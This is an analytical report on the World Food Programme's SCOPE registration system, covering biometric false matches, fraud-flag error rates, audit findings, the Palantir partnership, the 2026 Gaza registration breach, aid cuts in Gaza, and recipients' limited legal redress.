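WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) describes the main steps in using SCOPE. Staff or partner organisations enter a household's details in a mobile app or import an existing list. They can enrol each person in several programmes without registering her again. They then set what each programme provides, and SCOPE produces delivery instructions for the partner organisation or payment company that hands over the aid.

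If staff have taken biometrics, SCOPE automatically compares the new scan with existing ones and lists actual or possible duplicates. Country offices can also run this search at the registration desk, with or without an internet connection. Staff then have to review the matches, because SCOPE cannot determine why two records match. A woman may have registered twice to collect two rations, or she may have lost her card, moved to another camp and registered again in good faith. A clerk may have scanned a mother's finger for her child's record, or two strangers may have similar prints. Deleting one of the matching records corrects the list if the same woman registered twice, but it removes a real person if the records belong to a mother and child or to two strangers.

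Many recipients use a SCOPE card to collect aid. WFP had used 3.2 million of these cards by the time of the audit. About 58% of them, or around 1.9 million, relied on a fingerprint and 33% on a PIN, while the rest used an iris scan, a printed code or a photograph. If the scanner wrongly rejected 1% of genuine cardholders (an invented rate), about 19,000 people would fail the fingerprint check at each round of distributions. Manual workers and older people would be more likely to be rejected, because manual work and age wear down fingerprints. Enrolling more fingers helps, since a person with a worn thumb can try another finger. UNHCR and WFP took prints of all ten fingers when they introduced fingerprint checks at food distributions in Kenya in 2013, according to the Pulitzer Center. A person whose prints all fail still needs another way to prove who she is.

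The last step is reconciliation, which compares what people were due with what they received. Suppose a partner organisation gets 1,000 sacks of flour for 1,000 households, reports giving out 950 and returns 50. The totals balance, but they would also balance if the partner had turned away 40 households and given their sacks to friends. To catch this, WFP has to compare what each household was due with the record of what that household collected. In one country audit, WFP asked for this household-level check for both food and cash.

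WFP long had no standard system for tracking food from its warehouses to recipients. In 2023 it began building one, SCOPE In-Kind, for its operation in Ethiopia. By mid-2025 it had finished the rollout there and started in 17 other country offices, according to WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026). But WFP had not yet defined what staff must reconcile or the minimum data they need, and poor links between systems caused discrepancies in the records.

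Even a complete record doesn't show why a household did not collect its food. The recipient may have been ill or dead, or the scanner may have rejected her fingerprint. If staff noted the reason at the desk, WFP could distinguish recipients who did not come from those it turned away by mistake.

### Tens of millions of records

By the end of November 2020, SCOPE held almost 63.8 million identities and operated in 68 of the 85 countries where WFP worked. It handled transfers of more than $1.5 billion a year. But WFP was actively using it to manage aid for only 20.2 million people. The other 43.6 million records, about two-thirds of the total, mostly covered people WFP was not then helping through the system, and some were probably duplicates.

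Old records can help WFP find a family's details quickly if it flees again, and they make searches for duplicates work better. But a family that stopped getting food years ago gains little from the storage and still bears the risk that someone will steal or demand the data. WFP says the 2026 breach of its Gaza registration system did not affect SCOPE, according to The African Mirror's *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*.

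WFP has also connected SCOPE to other registers. In South Sudan, it exchanges recipients' data with the biometric register of the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN migration agency (Biometric Update, *IOM and WFP share biometric data to improve efficiency of aid*). By late 2020, more than 20 governments had asked WFP for SCOPE or for help building a similar system. WFP's auditors reviewed three of these projects, in Iraq, Namibia and Nigeria, and found that all lacked critical elements of data protection and a clear plan for handing the work over to the government. Given what happened to the refugee registers in Bangladesh and Kenya, people on a list that WFP builds for a government have good reason to ask what else the government may use it for.

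### A false match in a large register

As a register grows, so does the chance that a duplicate search wrongly flags an honest newcomer. Suppose a hypothetical system has a false match rate of one in ten million per comparison and a register of 1.5 million people. The chance that an honest newcomer falsely matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,500,000, or about 14%.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how many of the people registering are duplicates. Suppose 100,000 people come to register, 2% of them are already on the list, and the system finds 95% of these. It correctly flags 1,900 people. It also flags about 13,700 of the 98,000 new applicants, so about 88% of the flags are wrong. If staff treated every flag as fraud, they would wrongly refuse about seven new applicants for each duplicate they caught.

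To flag only one honest newcomer in 1,000, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 1.5 billion. It would then wrongly flag about 98 people, or 5% of everyone flagged, provided it still found as many real duplicates. Engineers can get closer to that rate by comparing several fingers or adding an iris scan. Searching only the records for one country or district also reduces false flags. At a false match rate of one in ten million, a search of all 63.8 million identities in SCOPE would flag nearly every newcomer.

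In 2020, WFP's auditors found that country offices underused the duplicate search. Some offices had not collected the data it needs. Others had no rules for handling matches automatically or did not assign staff to review them. This problem still existed in WFP's Aden office in 2025, where about 55,000 biometric records were waiting for review.

WFP could measure the errors by visiting a random sample of flagged people and by planting known duplicates in a test register to see how many the search misses. Results for each country could show whether people with worn fingerprints, such as farm labourers and older people, fail the checks more often than others.

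### When most fraud flags are wrong

A fraud model checks for a wider range of irregularities than a duplicate search does, such as dozens of households that share a phone number or collect their money within the same minute. It may learn these patterns from past cases or flag anomalies.

Suppose a model checks 10,000 households, and 100 of them (1%) are cheating. It catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest households. It therefore flags 90 cheating households and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged households are honest. The table shows how this share changes with other invented rates, assuming the model always catches 90% of cheats.

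| Households that cheat | Honest households flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90 | About 50 | 35% |

The same model is far more reliable where cheating is common, so a test in a district with a known fraud problem would overstate its reliability elsewhere. To interpret a flag, an agency also has to know roughly how common cheating is, which it can only learn by investigating some households the model did not flag.

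The family may have no food while staff review a flag, so review alone does not protect it. In the first row of the table, suppose a ration is worth $60 a month and a review takes two months. If the agency keeps feeding everyone it has flagged, it gives $10,800 to cheats. If it stops, it withholds $59,400 from honest households. The honest households lose 5.5 times as much as the cheats would have gained, whatever the size of the ration or the length of the review. Wrongly stopping rations is also harder to correct, because an agency can deduct an overpayment from a later ration but cannot undo two months of hunger.

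One objection is that some flagged entries are not real families, and if a partner has invented 500 households, continuing their rations would only sustain the fraud. The agency could handle this by asking each flagged household to come in person once, with any papers or neighbours who can vouch for it, and by continuing the rations of all who come. This would be hard on people who are ill or live far away, so staff would have to visit some of them.

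Many of WFP's fraud checks need no machine learning. The controls in the 2021 audit include matching records, limiting what each user can do and requiring different people to approve different steps. In Sudan, WFP went further and used analytics to look for anomalies in online registrations. Its wider plans for AI are at an earlier stage. In 2025 its inspector general's office advised it on its AI strategy and found its approach broadly in line with other UN organisations but behind the private sector in formal governance. The improvements the office wanted included a working model for governing AI. Before WFP lets machine learning affect anyone's rations, that governance model would need to cover a family's right to an explanation and to food while its case is reviewed.

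### What the checks can catch

The case for strict controls is strong where fraud is large, as it was in Yemen, where WFP found in 2018 that a partner was diverting food. According to the 2021 SCOPE audit, auditors had found in recent reviews, including one in Somalia, that people had used old versions of the registration app to manipulate recipient data on a mass scale and commit fraud. This could easily have recurred, because 41% of registrations in October 2020 came from outdated versions. In 2025, WFP's auditors found that duplicate or inconsistent registrations in Ecuador and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had given some recipients more than one cash entitlement.

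Weak checks can harm hungry people as much as strict ones do, because rations that go to invented households don't reach real families. During the pandemic, some country offices relaxed controls, including fingerprint verification, to serve more people quickly. This probably spared some recipients a wrongful refusal, but the auditors warned that it could also let fraud by partners and vendors go unnoticed.

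Mass manipulation through a registration app is mainly a risk from people who handle the records, such as staff and partners, because a family registering for aid can't alter thousands of entries. Some of the most useful controls therefore don't require suspicion of recipients, and they wouldn't exclude a woman whose worn fingerprints a scanner can't read. WFP can accept data only from current versions of the app, log who changes each record, and prevent the person who registers households from also approving their payments.

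SCOPE is also cheap compared with the money that passes through it. WFP estimated that headquarters and regional spending on SCOPE came to $47.3 million between January 2013 and September 2020, or about $6.1 million a year. SCOPE was handling $1.5 billion a year by 2020, so it would cover that cost by preventing losses of less than half a cent per dollar. But the estimate leaves out spending by country offices, which the auditors could not determine and thought was probably substantial. WFP could not say how much SCOPE had saved, because it had only recently set up a way to account for the costs and benefits of its technology projects. All the country offices that the auditors contacted recognised SCOPE's benefits.

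### The same problems in successive audits

WFP's auditors examined SCOPE's security and controls in 2015 and 2017. At the time of one of these audits, WFP was at various stages of introducing the system in 61 of 85 countries. WFP's management told the auditors it supported tighter control over users and their permissions. Permissions were still a concern in the 2021 audit, and in Yemen in 2025 some accounts combined permissions that WFP should have separated.

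Audits have repeatedly found similar problems with privacy. A privacy impact assessment is most useful before an agency collects any data, while it can still decide to take fewer details or no fingerprints. The 2021 audit found that most of these assessments were done after SCOPE was already in use, confirming audit findings from 2017 and 2019. In 2025, auditors reviewing WFP's data platforms were still calling for privacy risk assessments of SCOPE. That year auditors also compiled data protection findings from nine country offices. Some had written safeguards into their procedures and others had none, and WFP had removed its regional data protection leads in a restructuring.

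Progress was slow partly because for some time no senior manager was in charge. By early 2020, SCOPE had neither a sponsor nor a steering committee, so the technology division was setting policy that other departments should have decided. WFP had no clear position on when biometrics are appropriate. With no one in charge, a local office might take a recipient's fingerprints even though nobody at headquarters had decided whether that kind of programme needed them. The auditors rated SCOPE "partially satisfactory", with major improvement needed, and management agreed to appoint a sponsor and a committee.

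An evaluation of WFP's use of technology, which covered Bangladesh, Iraq, Jordan, Niger and South Sudan, warned that WFP could let recipients down because it gave them little real say over the technology and passed risks on to them.

The auditors' capacity is shrinking. Budget cuts in 2025 froze 11 posts in the inspector general's office. By the end of that year, 18 country offices had gone more than ten years without an audit, and the inspector general estimated that country offices considered low-risk would wait 13.7 years between audits. A country office can introduce a new registration system and collect data on a generation of recipients between audits.

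### Chad: strict checks for refugees, weak ones for residents

The quality of identity checks can vary within a single country. In April 2026, WFP published an internal audit of its work in Chad (AR/26/01; WFP, 2026). WFP had helped about 3.2 million people there in 2025, including about 1.3 million refugees, mostly from Sudan, and 1.6 million residents of the communities around them. Of all recipients, 99% were in SCOPE.

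Refugees had to show a refugee card and a ration card, receive a SCOPE card that let them into the distribution site, and have their biometrics verified before collecting aid. Residents who received short-term aid, for instance after a flood or a drought, did not even need a PIN. The Chad office explained that many residents could not read well enough to use a PIN safely, few had reliable national identity cards, and taking biometrics for a brief programme would be expensive and intrusive.

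These reasons are sensible, but the lack of a PIN or an identity check left residents' aid poorly protected. WFP gave partner organisations cards that were already active, then loaded them with food or cash that the holder could collect on the day of the distribution. A partner's employee could therefore keep a resident's card and use it. The payment records also listed 184,000 printed cards as undistributed, including 3,400 held by partners. About 52,000 of the 184,000 had been listed that way since the first quarter of 2025. The auditors could not tell whether the cards were in storage, in which case families may have been waiting for them, or whether staff had distributed them without recording it, in which case WFP did not know who had them.

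Extending the refugees' checks to everyone is not obviously the right solution. A refugee who has lost a card or whose fingerprint fails is more likely to be turned away than a resident, and the biometric data stay in a register after the flood has receded. WFP agreed to improve validation by the end of 2026 at distribution sites where PINs and biometrics are impractical. It could, for example, ask community witnesses to confirm recipients' identities and phone a sample of recipients afterwards.

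UNHCR maintained the list of refugees and relied on WFP to report absences, births and deaths after each distribution, but WFP did not do so consistently in 2025. A family with a new baby could therefore keep receiving rations for too few people, even if it passed every fingerprint check.

WFP's auditors called its complaints hotline in Chad three times in February 2026, and it did not work. About 37% of complaints in 2025 had come through the call centre. Staff offered two mobile numbers instead, but the auditors could not confirm that these made up for the loss. The complaints system also sent allegations of fraud and corruption to management instead of the staff responsible for them, and not all of the allegations reached WFP's investigators. The auditors still gave the Chad operation a fairly mild overall rating, "some improvement needed". They thought the problems were unlikely to significantly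 affect the office's objectives.

### Palantir's software and the case for using it

WFP began working with Palantir in a 2017 pilot. The company's application combined data on foods' nutritional value, suppliers, delivery times and costs, according to Common Dreams' *Breathtaking and Terrifying* (2019). WFP could use it to find a cheaper mix of foods with the same nutritional value. In February 2019, WFP and Palantir announced a five-year partnership worth a reported $45 million. The agreement was "pro bono", according to Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter to WFP from a coalition of campaign groups. According to the letter, WFP also contracted Palantir for $2.5 million of related support between 2017 and 2024.

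Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* reports that WFP said the pilot had already saved it $30 million. That would feed 125,000 people for a year at $20 a month, the cost of a full food basket in Kenya. The figure is WFP's own and depends on what WFP would have bought and shipped without the software. But an agency that buys 3 million tonnes of food a year can save a lot through small improvements in planning, and this kind of planning doesn't require recipients' names or fingerprints.

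However, WFP described a broader purpose in its announcement, listing cash transfers, supply planning and nutrition among the areas that better access to data would help. Cash programmes keep records of payments to individual households, so people had reason to ask whether the planning data would include recipients' data.

Critics objected to the choice of Palantir as well as to the data. Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* argues that Palantir's close ties to the United States government compromise WFP's neutrality, because the United States is a party to many of the conflicts where WFP works. Sixty-five organisations and individuals signed Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019), which warned that the partnership could seriously undermine the rights of the people WFP helps. Global Digital Justice Forum's letter cites Palantir's work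 for American immigration enforcement and its partnership with Israel's defence ministry, which began in January 2024.

The neutrality argument applies even if Palantir misuses nothing. If people in a war believe that a military contractor can see WFP's records, some may avoid registering, and an armed group may use the suspicion as a reason to block aid. WFP could address part of this concern by proving that Palantir has no access to recipients' data, but armed groups may still distrust the company.

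### Whether recipients' data pass through DOTS

WFP's Digital Operations and Transformation System (DOTS), which combines data from many of its other systems, is built on Palantir's Foundry software. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security and nutrition analysis service, told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that "there is no beneficiary data" in what WFP processes with Palantir's software, and nothing that identifies individuals. WFP's management repeated this in a letter to staff, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum.

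The campaign group Tech for Bad challenged this in a June 2026 report based on WFP's own documents. The report found that WFP lists DOTS among the main applications in the SCOPE "ecosystem" and gives its purpose there as "data reconciliation". This is evidence that the two systems are linked, but it does not show what data passes between them, and the consequences for recipients depend heavily on that.

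| What DOTS might receive | Would WFP's statement be true? | What could someone learn from the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each distribution site | Yes, if "beneficiary data" means data about individuals | How many people rely on a place for food |
| A row for each household, with a code instead of a name | Doubtful | When and where a household collected aid, if someone can link the code to a name |
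| Names, phone numbers or identity numbers | No | Who received aid, when and where |

Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, which discusses Tech for Bad's report, says that the platform's data include recipients "in aggregate form". That fits the first row and would be consistent with most of Bauer's statement. Totals would be enough to check whether the food that left a warehouse roughly matches what people collected. But WFP's auditors want country offices to check each household's entitlement against what it received. If WFP ever does that in DOTS, it will need at least the coded rows, which are still information about individual households.

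Even totals can be sensitive, because a sudden rise in rations at one site shows where people have fled. The routes and obstacles recorded in a logistics system also show how food reaches them. The Global Digital Justice Forum argues that such information could help someone restrict civilians' access to food, but acknowledges that there is no proof this has happened.

WFP could largely settle the question by publishing a list of every field that DOTS takes from SCOPE and having an independent reviewer check the list against the system. The reviewer would also need reliable logs of what Palantir's engineers can open. A WFP internal audit completed after March 2019 found that the agency did not monitor outside suppliers' access to its live systems and did not always remove their accounts when it should have. The finding concerned suppliers in general, and WFP may have fixed the problem since.

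A recipient has no practical way to check any of this. She may have agreed to give WFP her details to get food, but she cannot ask whether her record is in DOTS unless she knows that DOTS exists.

### The leaked audit and the renewal

In August 2026 France 24 and PassBlue, a news site that covers the United Nations, reported on a leaked August 2025 internal audit of the partnership. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum's letter, the auditors rated failures in privacy and risk management as "high priority". They found that WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns that people inside and outside the agency had raised since the partnership began, and that it had no "clearly defined exit strategy". The letter also says a 2020 legal review questioned a contract term that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". Campaigners fear the company could use this term to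 improve the products it sells to armies and businesses.

Since 2021, WFP's policy has been to publish internal audits, with some exceptions. The inspector general's public report for 2025 summarises an audit of data platforms that recommended better governance of DOTS. This may be the audit that leaked. If so, the summary is much milder than the audit itself. It mentions DOTS in half a sentence, in a list of improvements, and reports an overall rating of "some improvement needed". A WFP board member who read only the summary would not have learned that the auditors considered the privacy concerns unresolved.

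The lack of an exit strategy matters more as WFP builds more of its work on DOTS. Software that costs little at first can become expensive to leave once thousands of staff depend on it and the data are stored in a format other systems cannot easily read. WFP would then have less leverage to demand contract changes, including ones that protect recipients.

WFP renewed its Palantir deal for another five years, but the timing is unclear. On 10 August, *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP as still preparing to renew. The next day, Tech for Bad's petition against the deal, *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), cited the France 24 and PassBlue report that the two sides would sign that month. The Global Digital Justice Forum's September letter instead dates the renewal to July. APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026), which republished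 the letter in October, says WFP has "reportedly" renewed.

If the new contract runs its full term, WFP will still be using Palantir's software in 2031, 14 years after the pilot. Other agencies may be affected too, because WFP is preparing to lead a reform of supply chains across the United Nations. Tech for Bad has warned that data from organisations working with WFP could end up in Foundry without their informed consent.

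## Gaza: the 2026 breach of a food aid registration system

WFP registered people in Gaza through an online application, essentially a form with a database behind it, that it ran separately from SCOPE. People entered their own details, and WFP used these details to help decide who would get food and cash. On 14 May 2026, intruders broke into the application and accessed the personal details of about 600,000 households, in what may be the largest known breach of aid recipients' data.

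### Registering by phone

WFP calls the system the self-registration application and has also promoted it as People Portal. Before that, according to WFP, registering in Gaza meant long queues and costly travel. The agency's registration database held records of 1.8 million people by autumn 2025. By April 2026, more than two million people had registered remotely, nearly all of Gaza's population of about 2.1 million.

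*Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement that Access Now published with 11 other organisations and four academics, reports that applicants had to give names, dates of birth, a phone number, marital status and the identity numbers of family members. They also had to disclose pregnancies and disabilities, where they were living, how many times they had fled since 7 October 2023 and when they had last moved. WFP repeatedly urged people to update their entries whenever they moved or their household changed. As in the Rohingya camps, few families were in a position to refuse.

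Most of these details have an obvious use. WFP needs to know who is pregnant to offer extra nutrition, and where families are to send them food. But together the details also formed a regularly updated record of where most of Gaza's families were sheltering.

### How WFP chose people from the register

WFP said in annual reports quoted by Access Now that the application helped identify groups at risk, such as households headed by women. In September 2025 WFP's cash programme sent digital payments to more than 75,000 people, mainly displaced families who were not getting food parcels or other food directly. WFP planned to prioritise families displaced from the north in the next round, according to its *External Situation Report 67* (2025). In October the programme reached 245,300 people, paying each household 1,250 shekels ($372) a month. WFP then planned to add 10,000 households a month from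 the register until it reached 60,000.

These criteria don't require machine learning, because a simple database search could find every household that had left the north and was not on a list for food parcels. The method became less clear in July 2026, when WFP (2026) adopted a "vulnerability-based approach" to cash for 100,000 households. The most vulnerable kept their full payments and the others received less, so WFP must have ranked or grouped the households, perhaps using a formula, a points system or fixed categories. Neither WFP's descriptions of these programmes nor Access Now's criticisms mention automated scoring, so there is no good evidence that a model scored families in Gaza.

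Selecting people by location also gave them a reason to misreport where they were. WFP lists "location misrepresentation" among the problems with its web registration platform. Some people may have misreported their location to qualify for aid, and others because they were afraid to record where they slept.

### What WFP confirmed and what a whistleblower alleged

The fullest account of the breach is The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (2026). Its reporters, Goldberg and Loy, questioned WFP and heard from an anonymous whistleblower. WFP gave the date of the attack but said it could not answer their other questions about the timeline, so several of the events below are based on the whistleblower's account.

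| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gave this account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An "independent expert" warns of weaknesses in the application, through WFP's feedback line for recipients | Whistleblower |
| 14 May | WFP's cybersecurity team in Rome assures staff that it has resolved the problem | Whistleblower |
| 14 May | Intruders access the application | WFP |
| 15 or 16 May | WFP detects the intrusion | Whistleblower |
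| 31 May | WFP notifies people in Gaza through Telegram, a messaging app | WFP |
| 2 June | WFP confirms the breach to reporters and sends a second Telegram message | WFP |

WFP's spokesperson said the agency had taken "immediate action" to shut down the platform but did not say when. Both Telegram messages told people that WFP had paused the platform.

If the whistleblower is right, the Palestine office and the staff who handled the feedback line passed on the warning. The repair in Rome may have failed, or the intruders may have got in before it was made or through a different weakness. WFP would need to know which happened before it could safely reopen the application. 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by a Palestinian digital rights group, says that WFP's own staff had flagged the weakness. That may be a garbled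 account of the same events, in which staff relayed an outsider's warning.

The number of people affected is also uncertain. WFP assumes about five people per household in its cash plans. At that size, 600,000 households would contain three million people, more than live in Gaza. The register may have contained duplicates, or relatives may have registered separately. Even at 3.4 people per household, 600,000 households would include everyone who had registered, so the intruders may have had access to almost the entire register.

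According to WFP, the exposed data included names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and locations. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the locations included neighbourhoods. WFP did not list health details or displacement histories among the exposed data. 7amleh asked WFP to explain what "location data" meant, because the coordinates of a tent would be far more dangerous to expose than the name of a district. In early June, nobody had claimed responsibility, and it was unclear whether the intruders had passed the data on.

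### Late notice and limited advice

7amleh compares WFP's 17-day delay to a 72-hour benchmark for reporting breaches. European Union law sets a 72-hour limit for telling the regulator and requires that people at high risk be told "without undue delay". WFP, as a UN agency, follows its own rules, but the people affected by a breach of its data also need prompt notice so they can protect themselves.

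WFP may have needed a few days to stop the intrusion and work out whose data was exposed. If it had detected the breach by 16 May and acted immediately, the two further weeks are harder to explain. Using Telegram also left out people without a smartphone or a working connection. WFP had mobile numbers for these households and could have sent them a text message without a link.

The messages told people that aid would continue and that they did not need to update, delete or re-enter their details. They also warned people to beware of anyone who claimed to represent WFP and asked for information or money. The warning was sensible because WFP had already listed cloned registration pages among the weaknesses of its web platform, and a scammer who knows a father's name and identity number can sound more convincing.

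The advice was less useful to people who feared being found through the data. Aaron Martin, a data researcher at the University of Virginia who advises aid agencies, told Goldberg and Loy that it was unclear what people should do with the news "besides freak out". WFP could have given each family a secure way to check which of its details the intruders had accessed and what location was on file. A family that had moved since its last update would then have known that the recorded location was out of date. It could also have let worried people change their contact number or collect their food somewhere else.

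### Assessing the risk

The whistleblower said WFP had carried out "no risk assessment" by 31 May and had made no clear effort to reduce the danger to people in Gaza. WFP said it was not aware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. Access Now doubts that WFP could know of any misuse. People may report a scam call, but a family whose shelter is attacked usually cannot tell how the attacker found it.

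Access Now argues that Israel's military uses surveillance data and AI to choose targets, and could use details like those exposed. Neither Access Now nor 7amleh cites a case of someone using the stolen data to harm a person, but the possible harm is severe enough that WFP should have assessed it without waiting for proof. According to Goldberg and Loy, Israeli forces have killed hundreds of Palestinians seeking aid from WFP.

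A government can also obtain data by demanding it, and better cybersecurity would not protect people from that. On 20 May, six days after the breach, Israel's Supreme Court upheld a rule that aid organisations must hand over personal information about their staff or stop working in Gaza and the West Bank. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam had refused to comply. 7amleh wants the whole UN system to guarantee that it will not give data about recipients or aid workers to any party to the conflict in exchange for access.

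WFP had good reason to plan for a breach. In 2022, hackers gained access to personal data on 515,000 people held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, including records of missing people and their families. The next year, the Norwegian Refugee Council reported an attack on a database of thousands of participants in its projects in one country. A 2022 audit of WFP's work in Palestine found that the office had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data because it lacked technical capacity. The Red Cross has some of the strictest data rules among aid agencies and was still breached, so WFP should have decided what to collect on the assumption that intruders might one day see it.

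### An inquiry and redress

WFP said in June that it was investigating the breach. Access Now and 7amleh want an independent investigation, and 7amleh wants Palestinian civil society groups to take part. The whistleblower's account strengthens their case, because an inquiry would have to examine whether WFP's own security team wrongly told staff that the problem was fixed. Access Now also wants WFP to disclose exactly how many people the breach affected, and 7amleh wants it to report any failures to its executive board and donors.

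Neither group explicitly asks WFP to pay compensation, though Access Now wants it to consult affected people about redress. Paying each of the 600,000 households $10 would cost $6 million, which would probably come out of food aid unless donors gave more. Practical help, such as a new SIM card for someone receiving threats, could do more for the people at greatest risk and cost less overall.

By early June, WFP had met the duty to notify people, though late, and had given them basic advice. It is unclear whether WFP has since completed a risk assessment, published the results of its investigation, offered any redress or reopened the application.

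### Whether WFP should reopen the application

Access Now and its co-signatories want the application to stay closed until WFP has assessed the risks specific to Gaza and shown that it can prevent harm. They say an agency in any crisis should collect personal data only if it shows that the data serve recipients rather than donors' reporting requirements, consults the people affected, commissions independent security audits and limits how long it keeps records. They also ask donors to require outside security audits and help pay for them.

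They add that these safeguards must not delay aid, which may be difficult. As WFP promised, people already on the register could keep receiving food while the application was closed. But a family with a new baby, or one that had never registered, would need another way to reach WFP, and staff may not be able to get to every area.

WFP justifies self-registration on grounds of speed, access and cost. It says the application cut the cost of registering a household from $12 to $0.50 and saved $9.4 million in Gaza. At a saving of $11.50 per household, $9.4 million implies about 817,000 registrations. Registering two million people in households of five would take about 400,000 registrations and save $4.6 million. WFP's larger figure may reflect repeat registrations or smaller households.

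Even $9.4 million is only about 2% of the $450 million that WFP says it needs for Gaza and the West Bank from October 2026 to March 2027. Safety is a stronger argument for phone registration, because families do not have to cross a war zone and stand in a queue, and can report a new location soon after fleeing. WFP says families receive food sooner as a result, but does not say how much sooner.

WFP could keep these benefits while storing less data online. Suppose 10,000 households register or update their details each week, and WFP moves each entry to an offline system after seven days. Someone who broke into the online form would then find about 10,000 households' details instead of 600,000. People would have to contact staff to check an old entry, and WFP would still need to protect the full register. WFP had not disclosed how the intruders got in, so it is impossible to say whether this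 arrangement would have stopped them.

WFP had also planned to introduce SCOPE fully in Palestine in 2026. If it does, people in Gaza will need to know which of their old details it transfers and whether it deletes the originals.

### Half a million people lose food aid

On 19 October 2026, WFP announced that a lack of money had forced it to cut food assistance in Gaza by about a third. The table shows the main changes described in Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026), a UN News report.

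| Assistance in Gaza | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving assistance each month | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Food parcels per family | Two | One |
| Hot meals provided each day | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Hot meals in areas that are hard to reach | Every day | Every other day |

WFP also reduced the value of cash assistance for 75,000 families. It kept supporting bakeries that supply a third of Gaza's bread, so some people who lost their parcels may still have benefited. But counting recipients understates the loss of food. If all 1.6 million people had belonged to families receiving two parcels, the number of parcels would have fallen by about two-thirds.

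The October cut followed others in July, when WFP reduced cash payments by 40% for 375,000 people, according to WFP USA's *Funding shortfall forces the World Food Programme to cut food assistance* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports a 25% reduction for 75,000 people. The 75,000 probably refers to households, or about 375,000 people, but this does not explain the different percentages. WFP also halved food rations for 220,000 households that month and warned that it might have to make further cuts.

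About 1.4 million people in Gaza faced crisis levels of hunger or worse, according to the assessment that WFP cited in October. WFP had places for only 1.1 million, so it would miss at least 300,000 of them, or 21%, even if every place went to someone in that group. Some 200,000 people were in emergency conditions and needed food immediately to survive. WFP had enough places for all of them, so how well it chose recipients mattered most for this group.

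WFP said only that it was supporting "the most vulnerable". UN News and Xinhua's *WFP cuts food aid to 500,000 people in Gaza amid funding shortages* (2026) both reported the announcement without giving criteria for choosing them. WFP may have used the same kind of vulnerability ranking that it used for cash in July. That would fit its general guidance on reusing registration details, but it is unconfirmed whether the Gaza office did so in October.

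If WFP used the register, the breach may have affected the selection. In June, WFP had told people they did not need to update their details to keep receiving support. A woman who was widowed or displaced that summer might therefore not have updated hers. Unless WFP reopened the application or collected the information another way, her record would not have shown the change when WFP decided whether to keep feeding her.

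People also seem to have received poor notice of the cut. The Palestinian news agency WAFA reported that Rabie al-Daya, a 65-year-old who had lived in a tent for about a year, read in the news that WFP was reducing his aid. His case doesn't show how WFP informed everyone else, but the cut was publicly announced on 19 October and applied to that same month.

Neither UN News nor Xinhua mentions a way to appeal. People could try to object through WFP's feedback line in Palestine, which reportedly received the warning about the application. Without knowing the criteria, they would have had to guess what to dispute, as some refugees in Kakuma did. If WFP reserved 2% of its 1.1 million places for successful objections, those 22,000 places would cover about one in 23 of the people it had dropped.

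## Rules, complaint channels and who can enforce them

WFP and UNHCR share the legal immunity of the United Nations, so a person whom either agency treats wrongly usually cannot go to a court or a regulator, as she often could with a bank or a ministry. She has to rely on the agency's own rules and complaint channels, and on the governments that fund and oversee it.

### Immunity from courts and regulators

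The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity, and bars outside authorities from searching its premises or archives. A judge in Nairobi therefore cannot order WFP to restore a family's ration. Italy's data protection authority cannot inspect the servers at WFP's headquarters in Rome or fine the agency for the Gaza breach, because European Union data protection law does not override these immunities.

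Immunity also protects recipients. Without it, a court controlled by one side in a war could order an agency to hand over its register or its food. But immunity blocks a refugee's claim over a wrongly cancelled ration.

The treaty requires the UN to offer other ways of settling private disputes. Suppliers can go to arbitration and employees to UN tribunals, but recipients have no equivalent. Courts have not treated this gap as a reason to set immunity aside. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that the victims could not sue, even if the UN had failed in its duty to offer them a settlement procedure.

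Charities have no such immunity. EU data protection law covers a charity based in the EU even if the people whose data it uses live in Sudan. Those people can ask to see and correct their data. They can generally also ask for a person to review a decision that seriously affects them if a computer made it alone. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 contains a similar rule. These rights are hard to use from a refugee camp, and the right to human review does not apply if staff played a real part in the decision. A regulator could order a charity to correct a record, but probably not to pay the person a grant.

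Recipients can sue a government in its own courts, as the Kenyans in the refugee database did, though their case took almost three and a half years. Contractors have no immunity of their own, but a recipient has no contract with the company that runs an agency's software. The UN can also argue that records on the company's servers still belong to the UN and that courts cannot demand them.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

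The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities, or organisations acting on their behalf, use it to decide who can receive essential public benefits. Organisations that use such systems will have to provide human oversight and tell people that AI is involved, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

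An EU government that uses a model to decide on benefits for asylum seekers would clearly have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The governments of Togo, Jordan and Kenya would not have to comply when they choose recipients in their own countries. The Act covers a German charity that uses a model in Sudan, because the charity is based in the EU, but the high-risk rules would apply only if it were acting for a public authority, and receiving a government grant is probably not enough. A contractor must comply for systems it supplies for such uses in the EU. This may improve its products, but it gives no rights to a family in Yemen.

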